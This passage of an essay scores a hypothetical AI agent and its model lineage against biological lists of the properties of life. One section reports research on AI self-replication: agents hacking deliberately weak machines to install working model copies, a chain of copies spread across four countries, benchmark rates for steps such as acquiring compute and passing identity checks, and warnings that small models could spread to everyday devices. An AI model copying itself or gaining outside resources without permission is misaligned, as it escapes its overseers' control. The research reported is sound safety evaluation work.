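The hardest fault to find is silent data corruption, in which a chip gives wrong results without reporting an error. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Google estimated that this happened every week or two while it was training Gemini. At Meta, numerical faults of this general kind caused 37 interruptions, and engineers traced them all to seven servers. Some investigations took days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion had jumped by more than ten million. The engineers worked out which server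 had held those weights and then tested it.

Removing a broken machine from a job does not repair it. *ReviveMoE* (2026), which deals with failures while models are serving users, cites IBM's experience of monthly hardware failure rates of 2% to 5%, with many failures requiring repair by the vendor.

An agent does none of this work. The data centre's software handles recovery, and technicians replace the parts. Koshland's example of the heart is also a loose comparison, because heart muscle is part of the body, while a GPU is part of an agent's surroundings, like the heater in an orchid's greenhouse.

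An agent's own parts are software, which doesn't wear out. Its files can become corrupted, but a company can replace a damaged file with an exact copy, which is better than the slightly imperfect repairs that Koshland blamed for ageing. The agent may be able to reinstall a broken program on its own virtual machine, but it depends on someone else to keep a copy of its weights and restore them.

Regeneration therefore scores 0 on the strict reading and 1 on the functional one. Reinstalling programs could justify a strict score of 0.5, though this usually fixes a mistake or a bad setting, not wear.

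### Agents that pay for their own computing

Some developers have tried to build agents that earn their own keep. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, set out when such an agent would break even:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period. The costs on the right are for running the model, using outside tools, renting servers, paying transaction fees and repeating failed attempts.

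Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also mention a model that costs about $1 an hour to run in some configurations. Running it continuously for a week would cost about $168, so $200 would just cover it if the agent had few other expenses. But the agent and the model were different systems, and they found only limited evidence that agents could support themselves for long.

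An agent that blogs as samiopenlife has published accounts that are much less encouraging. In *79 days 2370 spent 50 earned*, it reported spending $2,370 and earning $50, so its income covered about 2% of its costs. In an earlier post, *What $15 a day buys you*, it wrote, "The budget isn't mine," and explained that a person had set its daily allowance.

Other projects make an agent's survival depend on its funds. The software developer Sigil created a program called the automaton with the rule "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." Another platform, build or die, gives agents shorter cycles and fewer tools as their funds run down. Its *paid-apijj* page shows an agent with less than a day's money left after six cycles of activity.

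Spore.fun, launched in 2024, has gone furthest. Its agents have their own digital wallets and issue crypto tokens to raise money. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) reports that some of them survived under market pressure while others went extinct. It uses the term "digital metabolism" for the way an agent spends its income on computing and storage. According to *Conversable Complexity* (2026), the agents can operate with limited human intervention, and their success depends on markets and online attention instead of a fixed test.

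An agent that reliably earned enough to cover its running costs would deserve a higher strict score for energy, because it would obtain its supply by its own activity. If it also rented a new server whenever one failed, it could get half a point for regeneration. It might also score higher on adaptability, since a low balance would work rather like hunger, and its responses would help keep it running.

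An agent that buys its own electricity would still score 0 for metabolism on the strict reading, because it does not turn the electricity into parts of itself, whereas people digest the food they buy. The term "digital metabolism" in effect refers to a budget. A dot's user pays for it by subscription, so none of this affects the scores for an agent like Puck.

### Scores for the six items

No item in this group gets a full point on the strict reading, and two fall short even on the functional one.

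| Item | List | Strict | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Koshland | 0.5 | 1 |
| Metabolism | Farmer and Belin | 0 | 1 |
| Chemically unique large molecules | Mayr | 0 | 0 |
| Compartmentalisation | Koshland | 0 | 0.5 |
| Seclusion | Koshland | 0.5 | 1 |
| Regeneration | Koshland | 0 | 1 |

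## Reproduction, descent and evolution

The last six items concern copying and its effects over generations: self-reproduction, improvisation, the ability to evolve, variable groups of unique individuals, common descent, and natural selection. Most of them describe populations, so each gets one score for a running agent such as Puck and another for its lineage. Koshland thought organisms need to reproduce to escape ageing. An AI agent doesn't, because its files don't wear out, but companies copy agents constantly, and some agents have copied themselves.

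### Copying a file and starting an agent

The simplest process people call AI reproduction is copying a file. When a company needs more capacity, it loads the same weights onto more servers, and the agents take no part in this. Hintze argues that a lineage of exact copies cannot evolve because its members do not vary.

An agent can also start another agent. Nisioti and colleagues describe agents that create "siblings" to divide up a task, and Voorhees's dot managed several threads in Codex. This is more like a bee colony raising another worker than a colony splitting in two, because a helper usually gets one part of a job, reports back and stops, and Puck's helpers are Codex threads, not dots. One could still argue that this is reproduction, because the unit of scoring is a running agent, not its weights, and one running agent has produced another.

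### Agents that copy themselves onto other machines

Self-replication in the stricter sense is closer to how a bacterium reproduces. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines it as an agent deploying a complete, working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The replica includes the weights, the code and the software needed to run them.

Some early tests were easier than this. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, told two agents to replicate themselves on the computer they were already using, and did not intervene after that. A trial succeeded if a separate copy with the same functions was running at the end. The agent based on Llama 3.1 succeeded in 5 of 10 trials and the one based on Qwen2.5 in 9 of 10. In one failed trial, the agent suspected a conflict between programs and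 shut down the server running its own model, which ended its run.

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues reported that 11 of 32 AI systems could replicate themselves, including some with models small enough to run on a personal computer. The researchers gave no help during the trials, but they had supplied the instruction, the computer and all the files.

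The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the skills an agent would need to copy itself in the outside world. Its benchmark, RepliBench, has separate tasks for steps such as buying computing power and passing a bank's identity checks. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tasks, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. Models did best on the early stages, such as getting money and computing power, and worse on installing a copy and keeping access to the machine.

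Success on separate tasks does not mean an agent can do the whole job. If an agent had a 60% chance of completing each of four independent stages, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. The tasks were also simplified.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole sequence. Each agent had to break into another machine and leave a working model there, with one prompt and no further help. The targets were deliberately easy, with a single weakness and no defences. An agent based on Qwen3.6-27B, whose weights are public, succeeded in 16 of the 48 runs in which it did not refuse, or 33%.

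Anthropic's models improved quickly on this test. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in 81%. But Opus had no access to its own weights, so it installed a Qwen model instead of a copy of itself.

These percentages leave out refusals, which were common in some models. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33% of the runs it attempted, but it refused more than half the time, so its rate over all 82 runs was 15%.

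In a further experiment, Air and colleagues started one Qwen3.6-27B agent on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each, similar to the time a bacterium takes to divide. The researchers then stopped the experiment.

A population of such agents would grow only if each agent left more than one working copy on average. With a one-in-three chance of success per target, each agent would have to try more than three targets, and every target would need a powerful GPU and a weakness the agent could find.

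Smaller models could remove the first of these limits. In October 2026, Anthropic warned that cheap, freely available models might be months away from spreading by themselves across devices such as smart TVs and ovens (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in Anthropic's tests, which were simplified and left out some security steps.

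In nearly all these tests, a person told the agent to copy itself. By late 2025, AISI had found no evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously. Air and colleagues cite another 2025 study in which more than half the models tried to replicate under operational pressure, though the researchers had set up that situation too.

Farmer and Belin's reproduction criterion does not require a desire to reproduce, which a dandelion lacks. An agent that can copy its own weights to a new machine after one instruction would therefore deserve at least half a point on the strict reading.

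Puck cannot copy itself, because OpenAI keeps the weights. The exception for mules doesn't help either, because a mule counts only through relatives that reproduce. No other dot can copy itself, and the Qwen agents are not close relatives. Puck therefore scores 0 for self-reproduction on the strict reading. It scores 1 on the functional reading, because OpenAI makes all the copies anyone needs. The best objection to the 0 is that a flu virus also relies on something else to copy it. But the virus starts the process by entering a cell, whereas Puck does nothing to start its own copying.

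### Models that help build their successors

A model can also contribute to reproduction by helping to make the next model, which is usually an improvement rather than a copy. AISI's *Technical primer*, from November 2026, describes agents at AI companies that write code, fix research infrastructure and run experiments. In some projects the agents also propose and test their own ideas, but people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

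Hintze's experiments with tiny self-copying models are a small example. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, wrote the code for the first of them and ran the experiments, while Hintze prompted it and checked the results. Hintze also asked nine leading models to write such a replicator, and five produced one whose offspring could also reproduce. These replicators could do little except copy themselves, so they were not successors to the models that wrote them.

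Writing code and running experiments are only part of making a real successor. The company also has to choose what to build, obtain the chips and data, and decide whether the result is good enough to release. But Koshland's one-sentence definition requires only that an organism be a partner in reproduction, and the agents that AISI describes meet that standard.

The lineage gets the credit for self-reproduction because no single running agent makes a new model. Many thousands of separate runs may each contribute a little code, and most agents, including Puck, spend their time on something else. The lineage therefore scores 0.5 for self-reproduction on the strict reading and 1 on the functional one. Whether a successor inherits anything from earlier models matters more than whether it is a copy, since children are not copies of their parents either. A sceptic who requires a copy could still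 give the lineage 0, because a successor is a new product.

### Changing the program

Improvisation requires a change to the program itself. Puck's memory changes as it learns about its user, but its program already allows this, so it counts as adaptability rather than improvisation. OpenAI makes the changes to Puck's models, so Puck scores 0 for improvisation on the strict reading.

It scores 1 on the functional reading. OpenAI can give Puck a new model while Puck keeps its memory and tasks, so the program can change within the life of one individual, which a rabbit's program cannot do. This resembles Koshland's imaginary council of wise Solomons, except that the council's members were humans improving their own species.

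Some experimental agents rewrite their own programs. In 2025, Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies its own code to produce new versions of itself. The system tests each version on programming problems and keeps an archive of working ones, so later versions can branch off from any of them, not only the current best. On one standard set of problems, the best version solved 50%, compared with 20% for the original.

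The harness evolved while the model's weights stayed the same. Hintze says that in work of this kind the language model supplies the mutations but does not itself reproduce. That is true of the model, but the harness is also part of the agent, and each version passes its code to the next.

Other researchers have tried to change the weights. Hintze lists models that write their own training data and learn from it, and populations of models whose weights a program merges and mutates. As far as Hintze knows, none of these systems also passes on a varied set of training texts and selects among the results.

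A commercial lineage changes its program mainly through new releases. Models now write some of the code for these releases, while people decide what should change. The lineage scores 0.5 for improvisation on the strict reading and 1 on the functional one. The Darwin Gödel Machine's own line could merit a higher strict score, but people chose its problems, so it was responding to a fixed test rather than to changes in its surroundings.

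### Variation among agents

Evolution requires variation, inheritance and selection. Mayr's item on unique individuals in variable groups is about variation.

Copies of a weights file are identical, but running agents are not. Puck has its own memory, files and permissions, so no other dot is quite like it. Two dots that use the same model are a little like identical twins who have had different experiences. Members of most species differ in their genes as well as their experiences, although aphids can produce genetically identical daughters and growers propagate most supermarket bananas as clones.

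Puck is a unique individual but cannot be a variable group, so it scores 0.5 on both readings. The lineage also scores 0.5 on the strict reading, because its models differ in size, training and ability, but only a few are in use at a time and each runs in many agents. On the functional reading it scores 1, because differences in memory, instructions and tools also count.

In evolution, mutations usually provide new variation. Hintze tested whether the tiny self-copying models could mutate without dying out. In each of three generations, 14 or 15 of the 20 offspring sampled were exact copies, and the rest had fatal errors. Hintze therefore added comments, which are text that a computer ignores when it runs the code. One harmless error then appeared in a comment, and all 20 of that model's offspring inherited it.

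Hintze also tested selection, starting with a model that copied itself badly. Each of the 100 models in a population got the same computing budget, *B*. A model spent *C* on its own training and *R* on each offspring, so the number of offspring it could have was

k = (B − C) / R, rounded down.

The first model could use up to 40 trillion calculations. It used 15.6 trillion for training and 1 trillion for each offspring, so it had 24 offspring, only two of which were exact copies. A descendant with two mutations had 25 offspring, of which 21 were exact copies. After 16 generations, the models' average rate of exact copying had risen from 5.5% to 92%.

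An earlier version of the experiment selected for fast reproduction alone. A mutant that hardly trained its model took almost every place in one generation. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

In another experiment, the program copied the weights directly and mutated them. Most populations with the highest mutation rate died out, but in 12 of them a mutation disabled the line of code that caused mutations. These populations then copied themselves perfectly and stopped evolving. In organisms, selection also tends to reduce mutation rates, but no organism can copy its DNA without errors.

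Hintze's results show that language models can evolve in the Darwinian sense, at least when they are tiny and run in a protected environment. Little of the variation among commercial models comes from copying errors. Engineers plan most of it by changing the design, data or training method, although they can't predict every effect.

### What one model inherits from another

A new model can inherit an older model's weights if a company continues training them, or it may inherit only some of the older model's code and data. Developers can also merge the weights of several models into one, which Nisioti and colleagues compare to crossover, the mixing of genes from two parents. They note that researchers can draw family trees of models and use them to help predict how well a model will perform.

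Models can also inherit from other models' outputs. Hintze used text from Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest language models with general knowledge, to train a new model of the same design. The parent had first learned to write the code for making an offspring, and the offspring learned to copy that code almost exactly.

The offspring learned much less of the parent's general knowledge. After about two days on one data-centre GPU, its advantage over guessing on a set of standard tests was only about a third of the parent's. It did worst on text least like the parent's usual output. Hintze expects further losses in every generation, and estimates that producing a population of 100 better-trained offspring would take about four and a half years on a single consumer graphics card.

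This kind of inheritance is partly Lamarckian, meaning that offspring inherit what their parents acquired during their lives. Farmer and Belin predicted that artificial life would evolve this way. They pointed out that a giraffe that stretches its neck does not have longer-necked calves, but that human cultures pass on what people learn, and change much faster than genes do.

Behaviour can also spread between agents that are not parent and offspring. If an agent copied a shortcut it saw a teammate take, the habit would have reproduced without either agent reproducing. Nisioti and colleagues distinguish a system that copies itself from a pattern of behaviour that spreads, as when people repeat a chatbot's phrases.

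A habit that spreads among agents could still affect a lineage if the agents stored it in memory, or if a company trained its next model on records of what they did. Otherwise it would disappear when the agents stopped running.

Inheritance is also the basis of Mayr's item on common descent. Ancestry partly defines classes of models. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, for example, belong to a family with a shared history. But OpenAI could put an unrelated model into Puck, and Puck would still be a dot, because a dot is a product with certain functions. A rabbit, by contrast, has to descend from other rabbits, so a machine that did everything a rabbit does would not be one.

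The lineage scores 0.5 for common descent on the strict reading and 1 on the functional one. Models inherit from several sources, but this doesn't lower the strict score, because bacteria also pick up genes from unrelated bacteria. Puck scores 0 on both readings because the history of descent belongs to its lineage.

### Selection by developers and customers

Developers decide which versions of a model to release, and customers decide which products to pay for. Nisioti and colleagues observe that economically successful models influence later ones, because developers fine-tune them or copy their designs. If this counts as selection, then AI lineages have all three requirements for evolution.

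Crops and domestic animals are a good reason to count selection by people as evolution. Farmers have bred maize for thousands of years by choosing which seeds to plant. Modern maize depends on people to spread its seeds, which stay attached to the cob, but it is certainly alive and its population certainly evolved. Farmer and Belin suggested that domestic animals are, in a sense, the first artificial life forms.

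But a maize plant makes its own seeds, and the seeds vary without the farmer's help. The farmer only chooses among them. AI developers do the choosing and most of the copying, and they plan much of the variation. Farmer and Belin noted that cars also "evolve" this way, as people change the blueprints. Hintze gives the example of bus timetables, which planners sometimes improve with a program that mutates and selects them. Such a timetable results from selection, but it can't reproduce and nobody thinks it is alive.

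AI development is somewhat closer to breeding than car design is. An engineer can specify the shape of a car door, but AI developers can't write a model's weights by hand, so they often train several versions and keep the one that performs best. Customers can also shape the next model without intending to, if enough of them cancel their subscriptions. Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for a similar process, in which people changed a breed unintentionally by keeping their best animals.

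On the strict reading, the lineage scores 0.5 for the ability to evolve, because it has variation, inheritance and selection but depends on people for much of each. Computer viruses, which evolved mainly through their programmers, also scored 0.5 based on Farmer and Belin's comments. On the functional reading, the lineage scores 1. Puck scores 0 on both readings, since no individual evolves.

Mayr's item on natural selection is narrower because it concerns how organisms came to exist. Maize passes easily, since its wild ancestors evolved for hundreds of millions of years before anyone farmed them. AI lineages have no such history, so the lineage scores 0 on the strict reading. It scores 1 on the functional reading, which counts selection by developers and customers. The Spore.fun agents that survived in the market might deserve half a point. Puck scores 0 on both readings.

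### Is a microscope alive too?

These scores depend on the assumptions that human selection differs from natural selection and that an AI lineage began with the first models. The astrobiologist Sara Walker rejects both in *AI Is Life*. She argues that definitions of life have failed because they describe individuals, when life consists of lineages. Dorin took the opposite view, that only individuals are alive in the ordinary sense.

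Walker traces the lineage of AI back about 3.8 billion years. She says complex objects need a history of selection to produce the information that makes them possible, so they do not appear spontaneously. Just as ravens could not exist until wings and feathers had evolved, ChatGPT could not exist until humans had evolved and developed language. Human selection is more directed than natural selection, but she thinks the difference may be only one of degree, because humans are a product of evolution. She concludes that technology is life, not a replacement for it.

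Walker anticipates the objection that this makes a microscope alive, writing, "A microbe is life, and surely a microscope is not. Right?" She answers by distinguishing "life" from "alive". Life includes every object that only evolution and selection can produce, such as a pencil or a satellite. Something is alive only if it is actively carrying out evolution and selection. A dead cat is therefore life but not alive, and the same could be said of an unused microscope.

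This answers the objection, but it makes her conclusion about AI much less surprising. If pencils and dead cats are life, an AI agent can be life without being any more like a cat than a pencil. To decide whether an agent has a good of its own, a biocentrist would need to know whether it is alive. On Walker's definition, Puck probably isn't, because it answers email and plans trips but plays no part in the selection of later agents. A lineage whose models help to design and test their successors has a better claim to being alive, though the people who choose among the results are also part of that process.

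Under Walker's longer lineage, two of Mayr's items would no longer distinguish living things from other things. Every manufactured object, including the chairs Mayr used as a contrast, would share in the common descent of life on Earth and be a product of natural selection. Walker might accept this, since she wants to replace the usual division between living and nonliving. But ancestry items that every manufactured object meets can't help us score AI, so the lineage here includes only the models and their copies.

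### Scores for the six items

On the strict reading, the six scores add up to 0.5 for Puck and 2.5 for its lineage. Puck's score is low partly because it is scored as an individual. By the same rules, a single rabbit would get only 1.5, with a full point for reproduction and half a point for being unique, but the rabbit's lineage would get all 6. Scoring the lineage raises AI's total but widens the gap between AI and rabbits from 1 point to 3.5.

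| Item | List | Agent, strict | Agent, functional | Lineage, strict | Lineage, functional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reproduction | Farmer and Belin | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Improvisation | Koshland | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ability to evolve | Farmer and Belin | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Unique individuals in variable groups | Mayr | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Common descent | Mayr | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Natural selection | Mayr | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

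## The totals under each list

A running agent such as Puck gets very different totals depending on the list and the reading. The table collects its 23 scores.

| List | Item | Strict | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koshland | Program | 0.5 | 1 |
| | Improvisation | 0 | 1 |
| | Compartmentalisation | 0 | 0.5 |
| | Energy | 0.5 | 1 |
| | Regeneration | 0 | 1 |
| | Adaptability | 0.5 | 1 |
| | Seclusion | 0.5 | 1 |
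| | Total out of 7 | 2 | 6.5 |
| Farmer and Belin | Pattern, not material | 1 | 1 |
| | Self-reproduction | 0 | 1 |
| | Stored self-representation | 0.5 | 1 |
| | Metabolism | 0 | 1 |
| | Functional interactions | 1 | 1 |
| | Interdependent parts | 1 | 1 |
| | Stability under small changes | 0.5 | 1 |
| | Ability to evolve | 0 | 0 |
| | Total out of 8 | 4 | 7 |
| Mayr | Complex, adaptive organisation | 0.5 | 1 |
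| | Chemically unique large molecules | 0 | 0 |
| | Qualitative phenomena | 1 | 1 |
| | Unique individuals in variable groups | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| | Evolved program for goal-directed activity | 0.5 | 1 |
| | Common descent | 0 | 0 |
| | Natural selection | 0 | 0 |
| | Unpredictability | 0.5 | 1 |
| | Total out of 8 | 3 | 4.5 |

On the strict reading, an agent scores highest on Farmer and Belin's list, with 50% of the available points, followed by Mayr's at 38% and Koshland's at 29%. On the functional reading, Koshland's list moves from lowest to highest at 93%, followed by Farmer and Belin's at 88% and Mayr's at 56%.

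Koshland's list changes so much because most of his pillars are jobs that keep a living system going, such as replacing worn parts. OpenAI and its data centres do most of these jobs for Puck, so Puck gets credit for them only under the functional reading. Mayr's list changes least because several of his items are about what a thing is made of or where it came from, and a company can't give Puck DNA or an evolutionary past. Farmer and Belin wanted a list that would work for life in any medium, and Puck gets full marks on three of their items under every reading.

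The two readings differ by 9 points. Four of those points come from metabolism, self-reproduction, regeneration and improvisation, which each go from 0 to 1 because something else does the whole job for Puck. The other 5 points come from ten items that each rise by half a point. Much of the disagreement about whether Puck is alive therefore depends on whether a living thing can leave those four jobs to others.

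Six items also have a score for the lineage. The last two columns of the next table show each list's total if those scores replace Puck's.

| List | Items scored for the lineage | Lineage, strict | Lineage, functional | Whole list, strict | Whole list, functional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koshland | Improvisation | 0.5 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 2.5 of 7 | 6.5 of 7 |
| Farmer and Belin | Self-reproduction, ability to evolve | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
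| Mayr | Variable groups, common descent, natural selection | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3.5 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

The substitution adds at most one point to a strict total. The combined totals describe an agent together with its lineage, so they should be compared only with totals for an animal together with its population. A rabbit scored with its population would get full marks on all three lists.

### What other things score

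We can put a total of 2 or 4 in context by scoring an individual mule, flu virus and computer virus by the same rules. We count the flu virus's time inside an infected cell, and the computer virus is a simple one of a few hundred lines. The table lists the items on which each gets less than a full point under the strict reading. Each gets a full point on every other item.

| | Half a point | No points |
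|---|---|---|
| Mule | Variable groups | Improvisation, ability to evolve, common descent, natural selection |
| Flu virus | Compartmentalisation, energy, regeneration, adaptability, self-reproduction, complex organisation, variable groups | Improvisation, metabolism, ability to evolve, common descent, natural selection |
| Computer virus | Program, energy, regeneration, adaptability, self-reproduction, stability, evolved program | Improvisation, compartmentalisation, seclusion, metabolism, ability to evolve, complex organisation, large molecules, variable groups, common descent, natural selection, unpredictability |

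Koshland counted starting over as a kind of regeneration, and both viruses start over with a host's help, so each gets half a point for regeneration. The computer virus gets no points for a container or for separate processes, because it works by breaking into other programs.

| | Koshland, strict | Farmer and Belin, strict | Mayr, strict | Koshland, functional | Farmer and Belin, functional | Mayr, functional |
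|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mule | 6 | 7 | 5.5 | 6 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Flu virus | 4 | 5.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Computer virus | 2 | 5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| Running agent | 2 | 4 | 3 | 6.5 | 7 | 4.5 |

The mule loses no points for being sterile. Farmer and Belin accept reproduction by relatives, and a mule's body replaces its worn parts, which satisfies Koshland's regeneration criterion. It loses points only because no individual evolves, and a rabbit or a human would lose the same points. Even so, its 5.5 out of 8 on Mayr's list is low for an animal that is plainly alive, and only half a point more than a flu virus gets.

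Bedau avoids this problem by counting infertile animals as alive through their connection with fertile ones, which take part in evolution. He says cars have the wrong kind of connection with the people who create and maintain them to count as alive, and an AI agent's connection with its makers looks much the same.

A dry seed scores lower than the mule. It has a program, a container and separate chemical pathways but is otherwise almost inactive, so it gets about 3 out of 7 on Koshland's list. That is less than the flu virus and only one point more than Puck. A low total can therefore mean that a living thing is dormant, and Puck's 2 does not by itself prove that Puck is lifeless.

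The computer virus scores one point more than Puck on Farmer and Belin's list because it contains all the code needed to copy itself and has some part in the copying, whereas Puck can't copy itself at all. On Mayr's list, Puck scores twice as high as the virus because it is more complex, less predictable and unlike any other dot. Farmer and Belin thought computer viruses were less fully alive than biological ones, and the computer virus's strict total on their list is lower, but only by half a point.

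The functional totals are less convincing as a test of life, because a high total mostly reflects how well an agent is looked after. On Koshland's list, Puck scores higher than the mule because OpenAI can change Puck's program during its lifetime and nobody does this for a mule. On Farmer and Belin's list, the mule, the flu virus and Puck all score 7.

Small differences between totals should be treated with caution under either kind of definition. In *The problem of defining life* (2026), Abbott and Persson scored 32 things, from snowflakes to humans, on about 30 criteria taken from textbooks and research papers. Viruses met 12 or 13 of the criteria, while red blood cells and sperm met 14 or 15. A statistical analysis then grouped the blood cells and sperm with living parasites, and the viruses with nonliving things. When Abbott informally asked 40 biologists at Lund University whether viruses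 are alive, they split almost evenly.

Which criteria a thing met could matter more than how many it met. If the researchers classed all the doubtful cases as nonliving, either feeding or homeostasis alone correctly separated the living from the nonliving. They did not score any AI system, but Puck takes in no material, so it would fail at least the feeding criterion.

### Four published verdicts

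Few writers have checked AI agents against a list item by item, but several have judged whether machines are or could be alive. In *How to Define Life*, an opinion piece in *The Scientist*, Loike and Pollack (2019) wanted criteria that would work for both robots and synthetic organisms. They defined life as the property of an organism with "any genetic code that allows for reproduction, natural selection, and individual mortality".

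Robots are not alive on this definition because they do not undergo natural selection, even though people can program them to replicate and terminate. According to Loike and Pollack, organisms whose DNA includes synthetic letters outside the standard genetic alphabet may qualify.

This definition is stricter than any of the three totals because of the items it includes. It requires everything on a short list, so one failure is enough to disqualify a candidate, and the list includes individual mortality, which is not a separate item for Mayr, Koshland, or Farmer and Belin. Under its strict reading of natural selection, Puck and its lineage both score 0. The mule is also a problem for this definition. Its genes do not allow it to reproduce, so it passes only if we apply the definition to the kind of code it has and not to the individual animal.

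One of their reasons has not held up well. In a passage reprinted in HotAir's *How to tell when a robot is "alive"* (2019), they argued that AI robots involve no uncertainty because people can control every aspect of a computer's functions. But engineers can't predict all the effects of training a large model, and Hintze's tiny self-copying models mutated and underwent selection. The objection that people do the selecting is stronger, at least for commercial agents.

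*AI Will Seem to Be Alive*, the second part of an essay by Brian J. A. Boyd in The New Atlantis, uses a test based on Aristotle. A living thing maintains itself, grows and reproduces, and can flourish or fail to. We can tell a healthy ficus from a dying one, but it makes no sense to ask how to help a deposit of iron ore thrive. A screwdriver or a self-driving car has only the purpose people gave it. Boyd thinks current AI falls short and that robots able to thrive as a salamander does are still some way off.

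He then imagines a spacecraft full of self-replicating robots on its way to the asteroid belt. He prefers to compare them to an ant colony rather than a virus, because a colony can thrive or fail to thrive. If the robots founded new colonies, adapted their designs to new surroundings and evolved beyond what their programmers expected, he would see signs of artificial life. *Will AI Be Alive?*, The New Atlantis' introduction to the essay, says that future embodied AI would be "in a partial but real sense, an artificial form of life".

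His low opinion of present AI fits the strict totals. He rates the robots higher mainly because he is judging a whole colony that does its own work, rather than a single system. On the strict reading, a robot that built others out of asteroid metal would get a full point for self-reproduction, and probably for metabolism and regeneration too. Flourishing is not on any of the three lists, though it is close to what biocentrists mean by a good of one's own. Puck could therefore gain several points without meeting the condition that matters most to biocentrists.

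In *Are Large Language Models "alive"?*, written when GPT-4 was new, De Collibus concludes more firmly that no AI application is alive and that it hardly makes sense to ask until artificial life is far more advanced. He argues that life and intelligence are separate matters, since a dust mite is alive without being clever. Organisms evolved intelligence as a tool for staying alive, and nobody has shown that intelligence can give rise to life. He adds that progress in simulating life has been much slower, and that the OpenWorm project was still struggling to model a single nematode worm.

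He was judging a language model, which is only part of an agent with its own memory and tools. His standard was the complexity of real organisms, which is closest to Mayr's first item, and he didn't use a list. But the scores support his distinction between life and intelligence. Giving Puck a much more intelligent model would leave most of its 23 scores unchanged, because hardly any of the items depend on intelligence.

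Intelligence can still help an agent earn points, for example by letting it copy itself to other machines or pay for its own servers. De Collibus called the route from intelligence to life unproven, but it would probably begin with skills like these.

The biologist Tom Ray came close to the opposite conclusion. His list in *Recognizing Life* (1995) had only two items, self-replication and open-ended evolution. He then imagined a consciously intelligent machine that could take part as an equal in a debate about life. The machine would meet neither criterion, but he did not feel he could deny that the process inside it was alive.

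Ray therefore proposed that we instead draw up a long list of properties that only living things have, and look for a genuine instance of any one of them. His examples include self-replication, evolution, flocking and consciousness. He regarded it as a matter of words whether we then call the whole system alive.

This method doesn't require a total, because a single item is enough. Puck gets full marks on four items even on the strict reading, but they would not satisfy Ray, because nonliving things have them too. Self-replication is on Ray's list, so an agent that copies itself to another machine might qualify, but Puck can't do that. Ray's imagined machine qualified because it was conscious, and consciousness is not among the 23 items.

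## What cluster views require beyond a count

A count shows how many properties something has, but not whether those properties are related. A room could score quite well on a list if it contained a battery that supplies energy, a photocopier that makes copies, a thermostat that responds to its surroundings and a filing cabinet that stores information. On a cluster view, the room is not much like an organism, because the four objects only happen to be in the same place.

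Philosophers discuss this as a question about natural kinds, groupings that exist in nature whether or not anyone finds them convenient. Gold is a standard example. All gold has the same atomic number, which explains why samples share a colour, density and melting point. Philosophers who apply cluster views to life think living things may form a natural kind too, although they share no single feature that explains their other properties as atomic number does for gold.

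### Boyd's account of a species

Richard Boyd's *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds* (1991) defined a homeostatic property cluster as a set of properties that often occur together, along with the mechanisms that cause them to do so. "Homeostatic", which usually describes a body that keeps its temperature or blood sugar steady, here describes a cluster that tends to stay together. Boyd's main example was a biological species, such as the rabbit.

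Rabbits have long ears, eat plants, dig burrows and produce large litters. Most rabbits have nearly all of these properties, but one that has lost an ear or cannot breed is still a rabbit.

The mechanism explains why the properties occur together. Rabbits, for example, breed with one another, which spreads genes through the population and keeps its members alike. Boyd later added several other mechanisms, including isolation from other species, shared selection pressures and limits on how embryos can develop.

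These mechanisms make the category useful for inference. A vet who has treated fifty rabbits has good reason to expect the next one to respond in much the same way. Boyd contrasted scientific categories with "fish fork", which people can define more or less as they like because they don't use it to predict or explain much.

Scientists therefore have to discover which properties and mechanisms belong to a kind, and how much each counts towards membership. Boyd thought some cases would have no definite answer. While one species is splitting into two, some populations fall between the two, and a definition that forced each of these populations into one species or the other would hide how evolution works.

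### From species to living things

In 2005, the philosopher Robert Wilson applied Boyd's account to organisms, which he treated as a kind within the larger kind of living things. Unlike members of a single species, rabbits, oaks and bacteria don't interbreed, so something else must keep their shared properties together. Wilson assumed that suitable mechanisms existed but said little about what they were.

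In *¿Es la vida un género natural?* ("Is life a natural kind?"), Diéguez (2008) compared Farmer and Belin's list with one from a zoology textbook. He found five shared features: lasting complex organisation, reproduction with inherited variation, stored genetic information, metabolism, and interaction with the environment. He suggested that the last three are so closely related to the first two that the list could shrink to organisation and reproduction. He concluded that life could be a natural kind on Boyd's account, which does not require a natural kind to have an essence.

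In 2013, Diéguez argued by elimination that life is a cluster of Boyd's sort. Otherwise, he reasoned, life must be a mere everyday concept, a category that people adopted by convention, or a single large individual spread out over space and time, as some philosophers regard a species. He rejected all three options.

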